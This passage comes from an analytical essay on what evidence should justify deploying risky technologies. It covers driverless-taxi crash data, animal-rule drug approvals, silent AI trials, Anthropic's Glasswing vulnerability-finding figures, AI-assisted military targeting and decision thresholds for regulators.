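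A driverless taxi that replaces an Uber adds much less driving, because Ubers also travel empty between passengers. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. A city could learn a lot by asking a sample of passengers how they would otherwise have travelled.

### Deaths

Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks deaths per mile are the most accurate available measure of safety. When Zipper interviewed him for an article published in January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. On this measure Waymo looks worse than the average driver, with 1.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles compared with a national rate of about 1.25 deaths.

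Raifman agreed that the fleet had not driven far enough for a clear conclusion. With only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 450% of the national figure.

The comparison also contains the counting error described earlier. The national rate is deaths divided by everyone's miles, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars. IIHS's data allow a fairer comparison. On ordinary roads in the four urban areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's two.

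Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately, but its count of serious-injury crashes includes deaths, and that count stood at about three in June 2026. Its fleet therefore probably had no more than three fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, compared with about six expected from human drivers. This is encouraging, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

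Liu's objection about slow roads matters most here, because crashes at higher speeds are more likely to kill. The 2.2 figure includes roads with limits above 45 miles per hour, so human drivers on the streets Waymo uses would probably have had fewer than six fatal crashes.

### Which claims the data support

A claim with all its parts stated, including the limits on what anyone has measured, might read:

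Up to June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis, supported by its remote staff, had less than half as many injury crashes per mile as average human drivers on ordinary streets in the same cities.

This survives even the harsh comparison, and the true reduction is probably nearer 80%. The evidence for some other claims is thinner.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer serious-injury crashes per mile | Very likely true, but the size of the reduction depends on about three crashes |
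| Fewer injuries to pedestrians | Strong in Waymo's data; IIHS had only one pedestrian crash to compare |
| Fewer injuries to cyclists | Strong in Waymo's data; IIHS found a crash rate 19% *above* that of human drivers, from three crashes |
| Fewer deaths per mile | Plausible but not shown |
| Safer than a sober, attentive driver | Plausible but not measured |
| Fewer injuries per resident | Depends on which trips the taxis replace |
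| Safer on freeways or in snow | Not tested by either analysis |
| Other companies' cars are also safer | No support, because they don't publish enough mileage data |

IIHS's result for cyclists is not evidence that Waymo endangers them, because the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times higher, and companies have to report even very minor contact with a cyclist. But a city that wants separate assurance about cyclists has only Waymo's own analysis.

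A city considering a permit for 2027 also has to predict how the next software release will perform on its streets. Waymo's record in five cities is good evidence that a similar service would reduce injuries per mile in another city with similar roads and weather. It is much weaker evidence for a city with icy winters, or for an operator that has just replaced its software.

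## Evidence when outcomes cannot be observed before deployment

Waymo's record is useful to a new city because people in five other cities have already shared the streets with its cars. Some products can't have such a record before deployment. Nobody can see whether a smallpox drug works in patients until smallpox returns. If a company gives security teams an AI model that finds flaws in software, nobody can observe what would have happened had the company kept the model to itself. In such cases, a decision-maker has to rely on evidence about something other than the outcome, and on an argument connecting that evidence to the outcome. Drug regulators in the United States have had written rules for this since 2002.

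### The Animal Rule

Researchers may not infect volunteers with anthrax to find out whether a drug saves them, and natural cases are too rare for a trial. The FDA's Animal Rule allows the agency to approve such drugs because they worked in animals. According to FDA's *Animal Rule Information*, it covers only products against serious harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents, and only if no other route to approval is open. The company must still show that the product is safe in humans. The FDA accepts animal evidence of effectiveness only if:

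- scientists understand reasonably well how the agent does its damage and how the product prevents it;
- the product works in more than one species expected to respond as humans do, or in a single species that scientists know to be a good model;
- the studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, which is usually survival;
- the data allow the company to choose an effective dose for humans.

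After approval, the company must study the product in patients if that becomes feasible and ethical. It must also tell patients, before treatment if possible, that the evidence of effectiveness came only from animal studies.

The FDA lists 19 approvals between 2003 and October 2024. Five are for anthrax, four for radiation sickness, three each for plague and smallpox, two for the nerve agent soman, and one each for cyanide poisoning and botulism. Several of the products, such as the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, were already in ordinary medical use, so doctors knew a lot about their safety.

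### Tecovirimat in animals and in people

The FDA approved the antiviral tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018. Smallpox no longer circulates and its virus is difficult to use in animals, so the evidence came from monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox virus. In one monkey experiment, no untreated animals survived, compared with 83% of those whose treatment began four days after infection and 50% of those whose treatment began after six days.

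Monkeypox virus also infects people, causing the disease now called mpox, but the FDA did not allow the same shortcut for that disease. People in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo were already catching it, so a human trial was ethical and feasible, as FDA's *TPOXX (tecovirimat)* explains. European regulators were less strict and authorised the drug for mpox as well as smallpox in January 2022. Mpox spread around the world later that year, and researchers began several placebo-controlled trials. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2026) gives results for four of them.

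| Trial | Patients compared | Healing with tecovirimat | Healing with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | 584 | Median of 7 days | Median of 8 days |
| STOMP | 336 | 69% healed by day 29 | 70% healed by day 29 |
| UNITY | 446 | Median of 13 days | Median of 13 days |
| PLATINUM-UK | 35 | Median of 6 days | Median of 6 days |

The one-day difference in PALM007 could easily be due to chance, and tecovirimat did not reduce pain or clear the virus faster either. Joseph Eron, a STOMP investigator, said scientists had widely expected the drug to work, according to CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*. In March 2026 the EMA recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox but left its smallpox approval in place.

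Late treatment may explain the failure. Patients in the trials started the drug an average of six to nine days after their first symptoms, when most already had sores. Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques* by infecting 32 monkeys and starting treatment on different days. Of the eight treated from day 2, only two developed sores that progressed. Treatment from day 5 still helped, but treatment from day 9 was largely ineffective. SIGA, the drug's maker, paid for the study, and SIGA employees helped design and analyse it. The staff counting the sores also knew which animals were getting the drug.

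The EMA thought this explanation plausible but unproven. In PALM007, patients who started treatment within four days of their first symptoms seemed to heal somewhat faster, but that could be chance. Few patients could get a diagnosis so early, so a drug that works only in the first few days might do little good in practice.

The original animal experiments measured survival, while the trials measured how quickly sores healed. In the new monkey study, early treatment prevented most sores but did not change how long the rest took to heal. Too few patients died in PALM007 to show whether the drug saves lives.

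The mpox trials should reduce confidence in the claim that tecovirimat works against smallpox, although they did not overturn an Animal Rule approval, since the FDA never approved the drug for mpox. The monkeys had the same virus as the trial patients, and the prediction still failed. The smallpox approval depends on a prediction from one species to another and from one virus to another. The main reply is that a lethal infection in monkeys resembles smallpox more than it resembles the milder mpox most patients had, and that doctors would treat smallpox early because everyone would be looking for it. The EMA accepted this reply and added that there are no negative human results for smallpox, but that is a weak argument because there are no smallpox patients in whom to test the drug.

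Tecovirimat shows that a good animal experiment may support a drug only under the conditions the experiment imitated, though one drug can't show how often the Animal Rule leads to mistakes. A government can still reasonably stockpile tecovirimat, because smallpox killed about three in ten of those who caught it, the drug appears safe, and nobody can ethically get better evidence before an outbreak.

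### Simulations and reconstructed crashes

AI developers can use simulations in a similar way. In 2021, Waymo's researchers published reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided all 52 crashes. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. It made no difference to the remaining three, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind.

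Developers can use simulation to find out how driving software responds to dangerous situations that nobody would stage with real people, and they can repeat the simulation after every update. The result depends on the simulated sensors working like real ones and on other road users behaving as they would on a real road. The second assumption is doubtful whenever the software does something early that a real driver would have reacted to, such as slowing down.

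Reconstructing past crashes also leaves out any new kind of crash the software might cause. If human drivers have H crashes, the software avoids a fraction a of them, and it causes N others, the total becomes:

H(1 − a) + N

Reconstructions of human crashes can estimate how many of them the software would avoid, but not how many new ones it would cause. If human drivers would have 100 crashes, software that avoids 80 of them but causes 90 new ones would perform very well in the reconstructions and raise the total to 110. A developer can look for new crashes by simulating large samples of ordinary driving, but will find only the problems that the simulator is realistic enough to produce. A stronger test is for the developer to publish the simulator's predictions for a new city before the cars go there, and then compare them with what happens.

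### Running a system silently

In a silent run, an AI system makes decisions about live cases, but nobody sees or acts on its decisions. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes how a children's hospital in Toronto did this with a model meant to identify which infants with swollen kidneys had a blockage. The model had scored 0.90 in development but scored 0.50, no better than guessing, in the first silent run. Because the run was silent, this failure did not affect any child's care. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for this, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

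A silent run can show how accurate a system is on current cases and how often it disagrees with staff, but not what would happen if staff followed it, because only the staff's decisions are carried out during the run.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs treatment software for 1,000 patients without showing doctors its recommendations. The software and the doctors agree on treatment for 900 patients, 40 of whom die. They disagree about the other 100, 20 of whom die after getting the treatment the doctors chose. If the doctors had followed the software, anywhere from none to all of those 100 patients might have died, so total deaths would have been between 40 and 140, compared with the actual 60. The hospital can't tell from these results whether following the software would reduce or increase deaths.

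Even this range assumes that the doctors would treat the other 900 patients as they do now. Staff often change how they work once they see a system's advice, as they did in the Colorado child-protection trial. The hospital could learn much more by randomising treatment for patients whose doctors disagree with the software's advice, if independent experts are also divided about how to treat them.

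### The heart-rhythm drugs that raised deaths

Simulations and silent runs usually measure performance, so the decision-maker has to assume that better performance means less harm. Performance is then a surrogate outcome, and a surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse.

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, and some thought it would be wrong to give patients a placebo. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice anyway. Its investigators first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, then randomised those for whom it did. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned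 to placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the risk of death even though they suppressed the extra beats.

The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, apparently including triggering more dangerous rhythms. A surrogate can safely replace the outcome only if it captures all the treatment's effects on that outcome, good and bad. A driverless car that brakes harder for every possible hazard might score better on a hazard test but be rear-ended more often. To rely on the test, a regulator needs evidence that software versions with better scores have also had fewer injuries on the road.

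### When more data can't help

Collecting more data is the usual response to uncertainty, but it doesn't always help. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, explain why. Write O for everything an analyst can observe and Z for something hidden. A theory about the hidden part is a rule q(z | o), which gives the probability of each hidden state for each observation. The theory and the data together imply:

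p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

Summing over the hidden states gives back p(o), whichever q the analyst chose. Two theories can therefore disagree completely about Z and fit the observations equally well. More observations of the same kind make the estimate of p(o) more precise but provide no information about q.

One of their examples is the number of cases in an epidemic. A thousand reported cases could mean 10,000 infections of which doctors detected 10%, or 2,000 infections of which they detected half. Another month of reports won't show which is right, but testing a random sample of the population would, because it is a different kind of evidence. Assumptions can also narrow the possibilities if someone can justify them.

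The hospital with the silent software is in the same position. If it ran the software for 10,000 patients and the proportions stayed the same, the possible number of deaths could be anywhere from 400 to 1,400, compared with an actual 600. Mukundan and colleagues suggest that when evidence leaves a range like this, a regulator should ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range, and here it is not. Their paper is mainly about judgements of individual people, such as job applicants, but the argument applies equally to claims about harm that a system has prevented.

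### Releasing a powerful model to defenders

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws in software. Anthropic describes the project as a step toward "giving defenders a durable advantage" (quoted in Cyber Magazine, 2026). As a benefit claim, this means that fewer attacks would succeed if defenders had the model than if they didn't. The project started with about 50 partners and later added 150 organisations. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software and publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026).

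| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |
| Attacks prevented | Not counted |

A week later the security company VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, published a harsh assessment by its researcher Patrick Garrity. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at 217, only 15 more than in September. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas its dashboard counts every flaw that maintainers have patched. The dashboard total was 421 when Garrity looked at it in September, and it rose by 208 in about two months. Fixing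 has therefore not stalled, but maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, partly because many of the reports are recent.

VulnCheck also noted that entries marked as duplicates had jumped from two to 1,670, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says instead that many of the reports duplicated Anthropic's own earlier findings.

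The critics have a stronger case about the burden on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company can't check findings as fast as its models produce them. Anthropic has sent maintainers 3,225 reports without outside review. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real may still be correct, because it covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. But the figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

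Anthropic's model also tends to overstate the severity of flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for flaws that both the model and the maintainers assessed. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

But the count leaves out flaws that partners fix in their own products. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and Anthropic says that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. These fixes may matter more than the open-source ones, but outsiders have less information about them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving them details. The ledger partly addresses this complaint. It contains a digital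 fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which outsiders can use to check the details once Anthropic publishes them. However, it has only 7,349 entries, so it leaves out most of the 37,966 possible flaws.

The number of fixes is itself a surrogate for security. A fix protects only people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where to look on machines that nobody has updated. The fix may also be faulty, especially if maintainers use AI to clear their backlog. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six complex flaws under various conditions. The models rarely repaired a flaw fully and often closed only some of the ways to exploit it.

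There is very little evidence about attacks prevented. Anthropic reports that the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but it did so by detecting fraud, not by fixing a flaw. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this to mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers. If attackers would have exploited only those two without the project, it prevented nothing. But if they would have exploited 44 and fixes arrived in time for 42, the count would still be two. A larger sample, such as 4,420 flaws with 20 exploited, would have the same problem.

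Two other kinds of evidence could separate these accounts. The first is how often other people independently find the same flaws, since attackers could presumably find those too. Garrity identified 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so independent discovery does happen. The second is a comparison of break-ins between organisations with and without access. When Anthropic added 150 organisations, it could have randomised the order in which they joined and compared those that had access with those still waiting. This would probably understate the benefit, because patches also protect organisations outside the project, but it would at least measure break-ins.

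The public record shows that the model finds real flaws and that maintainers and companies have fixed many of them, but it doesn't show whether fewer attacks succeed. A complete answer would also require a count of any attacks made with the model after a leak or misuse by a partner, and an estimate of how long defenders keep their advantage once attackers have similar models.

### AI targeting and civilian deaths

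Some people claim that AI can make war less deadly for civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2010 that armed robots could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers because they don't act out of fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. In 2018 the US government told a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons that such technology could help commanders notice civilians, predict a weapon's effects and identify targets more accurately. These are reasons to expect a benefit, but neither Arkin nor the government had measurements of civilian deaths with and without AI targeting.

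Accurate identification alone would not show a benefit. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence officers said had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that a sample check had found it right about 90% of the time, and that early in the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts. If the officers' account is right, civilian deaths depended at least as much on the army's strike policy as on the software's accuracy.

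The number of strikes matters too, just as the number of miles matters for driverless cars. Suppose AI halves civilian deaths from 0.4 to 0.2 per strike but lets an army carry out 1,000 strikes instead of 300. Total civilian deaths would rise from 120 to 200. Speed is a main attraction of these systems, so a claim that they spare civilians should cover deaths across the whole campaign.

The question became urgent in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports that cite US officials and blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The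 Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26.

The companies involved dispute or don't know what part AI played. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

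The public facts fit several accounts. The software may have proposed the school as a target, perhaps from outdated data. Analysts may have chosen it from the same outdated data, with the software only speeding up the paperwork. Or the software may have played no part in the choice but left reviewers with so many targets that they missed a warning. A missile hits the school in each account, so further reports of similar strikes would not show which is right. Investigators would need to see what the software recommended, how old its information was, who received the warnings and how long each reviewer spent on the target.

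Even a full explanation of Minab would not show whether AI targeting spares civilians overall, because armies also bombed schools by mistake before they had AI. To find out, an independent body would need records of comparable strikes planned with and without the software, and its own count of the dead. A military that can't release such records could at least let outsiders run the software on old target files, including those for sites that had since become schools or clinics, and report how many of those sites the software failed to flag.

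## Setting the standard of proof

Substitutes for a trial leave some doubt about whether a benefit claim is true, so a decision-maker has to choose how much doubt to accept. The right amount depends on how many people would die if a false claim were accepted and how many would die if a true one were rejected.

### The basic rule

Suppose, with invented figures, that a city expects 200 road deaths over the next ten years. If an operator's claim about its driverless taxis is true, admitting them will reduce the total to 100. If the claim is false, the total will rise to 500. Write B for the lives that deployment saves if the claim is true (100), H for the lives it costs if the claim is false (300), and p for the probability that the claim is true. On average, deployment saves pB − (1 − p)H lives, which is more than zero only if:

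p > H/(B + H)

Here the threshold is 300/400, or 0.75. A city that is 60% sure of the claim should refuse the permit, although the claim is probably true, because on average the taxis would cause 60 more deaths than they prevent (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60). The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the same threshold formula in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

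The rule also determines how strong new evidence has to be. Suppose the city starts with a probability of 0.3, perhaps because about three in ten similar claims have held up. Those are odds of 3 to 7, while a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by seven. By Bayes' rule, it does this if it is seven times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. For any starting probability p₀, the factor needed is:

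(H/B) × (1 − p₀)/p₀

An official who starts with a probability of 0.1 needs a Bayes factor of 27, and one who starts at 0.6 needs a factor of only 2. They can read the same study honestly and vote differently, so each should write down a starting probability before seeing the results.

A good randomised trial might find a benefit 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A positive result is then 16 times more likely if the claim is true, which raises the city's probability from 0.3 to 0.87. If confounding makes an observational study find a benefit for 20% of false claims instead, a positive result is only four times more likely if the claim is true, and the probability rises only to 0.63. A second positive observational study would raise it to 0.87 only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, which is doubtful when both rely on the operator's own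 mileage figures.

A safety claim can usually be false without being disastrous. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the taxis save 100 lives, a 30% chance that they make no difference and a 10% chance that they cost 300 lives. If the claim is false, the average loss, H, is 75 lives. The threshold therefore falls to 75/175, or 0.43, which is below 60%, so the city should admit the taxis. Because the threshold depends on H, much of the argument about a permit is likely to be about H, and the sponsor should have to explain what would happen if its claim were wrong.

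### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A city can quickly suspend a taxi permit, but a developer that publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) can't get the copies back. This difference greatly affects the standard of proof if better evidence is on its way.

Suppose that the deaths in the taxi example are spread evenly over ten years, that the city is 80% sure of the claim, and that a study in another city will settle it within a year.

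| Choice | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|
| Admit the taxis permanently | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 |
| Wait a year, then admit them only if the claim is true | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |
| Admit them now and remove them after a year if the claim is false | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74 |

Permanent admission passes the basic test but saves far fewer lives than waiting. If the city would lose a share d of the benefit by waiting (0.1 here), permanent admission is better only if p exceeds H/(dB + H), which is 300/310, or 0.97. If the city can remove the taxis after a year, p again needs to exceed only 0.75. Writing about the development of wild land in 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible step.

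Waiting has this value only if somebody is gathering evidence in the meantime. Otherwise, the city loses a year's benefit without learning anything. Similarly, removing the taxis after a year works only if a year of driving would reveal the problem, which is realistic for injuries but probably not for deaths.

### Bystanders who gain nothing

The basic rule adds up lives regardless of whose they are. If a system would certainly save 100 passengers and kill 40 more pedestrians, the rule favours it by 60 lives, but the pedestrians' families would reasonably object.

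A decision-maker can instead apply the rule to each group separately. But for a group with nothing to gain, B is zero and the threshold becomes H/H, or 1, so only certainty would be enough. Hardly any technology could meet that standard. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker condition in 2003, under which society may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, a pedestrian endangered by an ambulance today may need one next year. The condition would be harder to meet for driverless lorries that pass through a village without stopping, and their operator might have to offer the village something in return.

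### The argument that delay costs lives

Supporters of early deployment argue that regulators notice the deaths a new system causes and overlook those it would have prevented. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra, who had co-written *Driving to Safety*, and David Groves tried to measure the harm caused by delay. They compared allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

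A RAND model projected American road deaths in 500 scenarios, which varied in factors such as how fast people bought self-driving cars, how fast those cars improved, how much more people drove and how much safer ordinary cars became. Developers improve self-driving cars using experience from the road, so launching them early speeds up their improvement. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios.

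| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars in the early scenario are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, and launching them early saves 520,000 more lives. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the report's broader finding that the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions in the long term.

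The model assumes that the cars are 10% safer at launch. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to verify this. By the method in *Driving to Safety*, a fleet would need to drive roughly 50 billion miles to show a 10% reduction in deaths, which would take about 240 years at 4 million miles a week.

The decision rule can allow for this doubt. If the claim is true, the early launch saves 520,000 more lives than waiting. Suppose that if it is false, the cars kill 20,000 people before regulators withdraw them, and better cars still arrive in 2040. The threshold is then 20,000/540,000, or about 4%, so even a doubtful claim would justify an early launch. But Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. In that case the country would also lose the 580,000 lives the later cars would have saved, and the threshold would rise to about 54% (600,000/1,120,000).

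Kalra thought the right policy probably lay between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a driverless-car company, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the report. The case for releasing a system early is convincing when the system improves through use and regulators can withdraw it before many people die. It is much weaker when the system stays the same after release, because releasing it early then brings the benefit sooner without increasing it.

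### Precaution

People who favour precaution want the sponsor to prove safety first. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions put the whole burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new activity.

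The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because refusing a new technology can also be dangerous. For example, Slotkin could cite the Rio wording in support of driverless cars, since crashes are a serious and irreversible harm and the cars may be a cost-effective measure against them.

Precaution is easier to defend when it is limited to cases where the harm would be very large and permanent and little would be lost by waiting. The threshold for irreversible decisions, H/(dB + H), has the same effect. It approaches 1 as d approaches zero, so the sponsor then needs something close to proof. This standard would seldom prevent a city from admitting a few hundred taxis, but it could easily prevent the open release of a model that might help people make weapons.

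### Stricter proof for people who have not consented

Many people think that a sponsor should need stronger evidence when a system endangers bystanders, who have not agreed to the risk.

Some regulators already set stricter limits on risks that are imposed on people. In guidance from 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to a risk for the benefit of society. That tenfold difference is much smaller than the one the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed in 1969, when he estimated that people tolerate voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones. Later researchers disputed his figure.

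An absolute limit like this is awkward for a system meant to replace something dangerous. Road crashes kill 39,000 of about 340 million US residents a year, or roughly one in 8,700, which is already above the British limit for the public. Cyclists have not consented to the risk from human drivers either. If a cyclist gains as much from safer taxis as a passenger does, a higher threshold could leave the cyclist worse protected.

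This reply works only when bystanders share in the benefit. Their lack of consent is then a reason to count them separately and show them the evidence, but it doesn't clearly justify a higher threshold. When the benefit goes to someone else, bystanders have good reason to demand stronger proof, and a regulator who can't ask each of them should demand it on their behalf.

### The 2025 dispute over evidence-based AI policy

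Governments considering restrictions on AI also have to decide how much evidence of harm to require first. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that demanding too much would lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They wanted governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and proposed 15 goals for such rules.

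Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based policy in the journal Science later that year. They thought policy should follow scientific evidence as it develops, but they also wanted governments to help produce that evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release, protecting outside researchers who look for flaws and monitoring harm afterwards. The two groups agreed about much of what to do next. The main difference was that Casper and his co-authors worried more about what happens while the evidence is missing.

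The decision rule supports Casper's side on that point, because it makes neither permission nor refusal the default. The city in the taxi example should permit deployment only if the probability that the claim is true is above 0.75. If it instead permitted anything unless it was 95% sure that the claim was false, it would admit taxis whose claim had a 50% chance of being true, and on average 100 more people would die than if it refused them. A government can have good reasons to leave most products alone, such as the cost of reviewing them all, but those reasons are weak for a system that can kill people.

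A strong reply from Bommasani's side is that p and H are often guesses, and a government that acts on guesses will sometimes ban something useful. A sponsor can do more than anyone else to improve those guesses, since it controls the system and usually the data. That is a practical reason to make the sponsor supply the evidence, whatever threshold the regulator chooses.

### The FDA's plausible mechanism framework

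Drug regulators have begun to write down what evidence they will accept when a standard trial is impossible. Some genetic diseases affect so few people that nobody could assemble a control group. In one extreme case, a baby known as KJ received the first personalised CRISPR gene-editing therapy. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft recommendations for therapies of this kind, titled *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*.

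The legal standard stays the same. A company still needs "substantial evidence" that its product works, meaning at least one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. As the law firm's summary Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (2026) explains, the change is in what can count as that study. The first study in humans may provide the main evidence, and the comparator may be the patient's own condition before treatment. According to the FDA, the company should:

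- identify the abnormality that causes the disease;
- show that the therapy acts on that cause or on a process close to it;
- have good data on how the disease progresses in untreated patients;
- confirm that the therapy reached or edited its target;
- show, for traditional approval, that patients improved, or that a biomarker known to predict improvement did.

Few AI sponsors could meet these conditions. A company with millions of users can't argue that there are too few people to study. The FDA also wants more than a plausible mechanism. A driverless car removes a known cause of crashes because it never gets drunk, but a gene-therapy company with an equally good mechanism would still have to show that its patients got better.

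The framework also offers an approach to software updates. Once the FDA has approved a gene-editing product, the company may be able to add versions for mutations that nobody in the study had, if the evidence for the shared mechanism is strong. By the same reasoning, a regulator might accept a small software change without new injury data if the developer shows that everything else works as before. This wouldn't apply to a retrained model, because any of its behaviour may have changed.

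The main dispute is over how widely the FDA should apply the framework. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), the lawyer Holly Fernandez Lynch and the physician Steven Joffe support it for diseases that affect one or a few patients, but worry that the FDA will lower its standards by applying it more widely. They have some grounds for concern, since Tracy Beth Høeg, then a senior FDA official, said it might apply even to common diseases. In a separate announcement, agency leaders indicated that one good study plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for common diseases too, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

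Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports the opposite complaint from patient groups, who fear that requiring data on untreated patients will exclude many rare diseases. But the requirement is hard to give up, because without those data there is no comparator. Ropes & Gray notes that the FDA had recently declined to approve several rare-disease treatments with this kind of evidence and had asked for randomised trials, so the agency may be less flexible in practice than in its guidance.

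The February document is a nonbinding draft. The FDA received 154 comments on it, according to RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program*. In October 2026 the agency published another draft. Jensen's *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (2026) describes it as an approval framework for therapies that help different groups of patients with the same disease. That month the agency also began work on a broader framework for rare diseases (FDA, 2026). In the FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (November 2026), acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas wrote that the agency would use comments from a public meeting to shape the broader framework.

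### European guidance on single-arm trials

In a single-arm trial, everyone gets the treatment. European law generally requires drug companies to run controlled trials, randomised if possible, and to justify any other design. EMA's *Reflection paper on establishing efficacy based on single-arm trials* (2024) explains what a company has to show if its main evidence comes from a single-arm trial.

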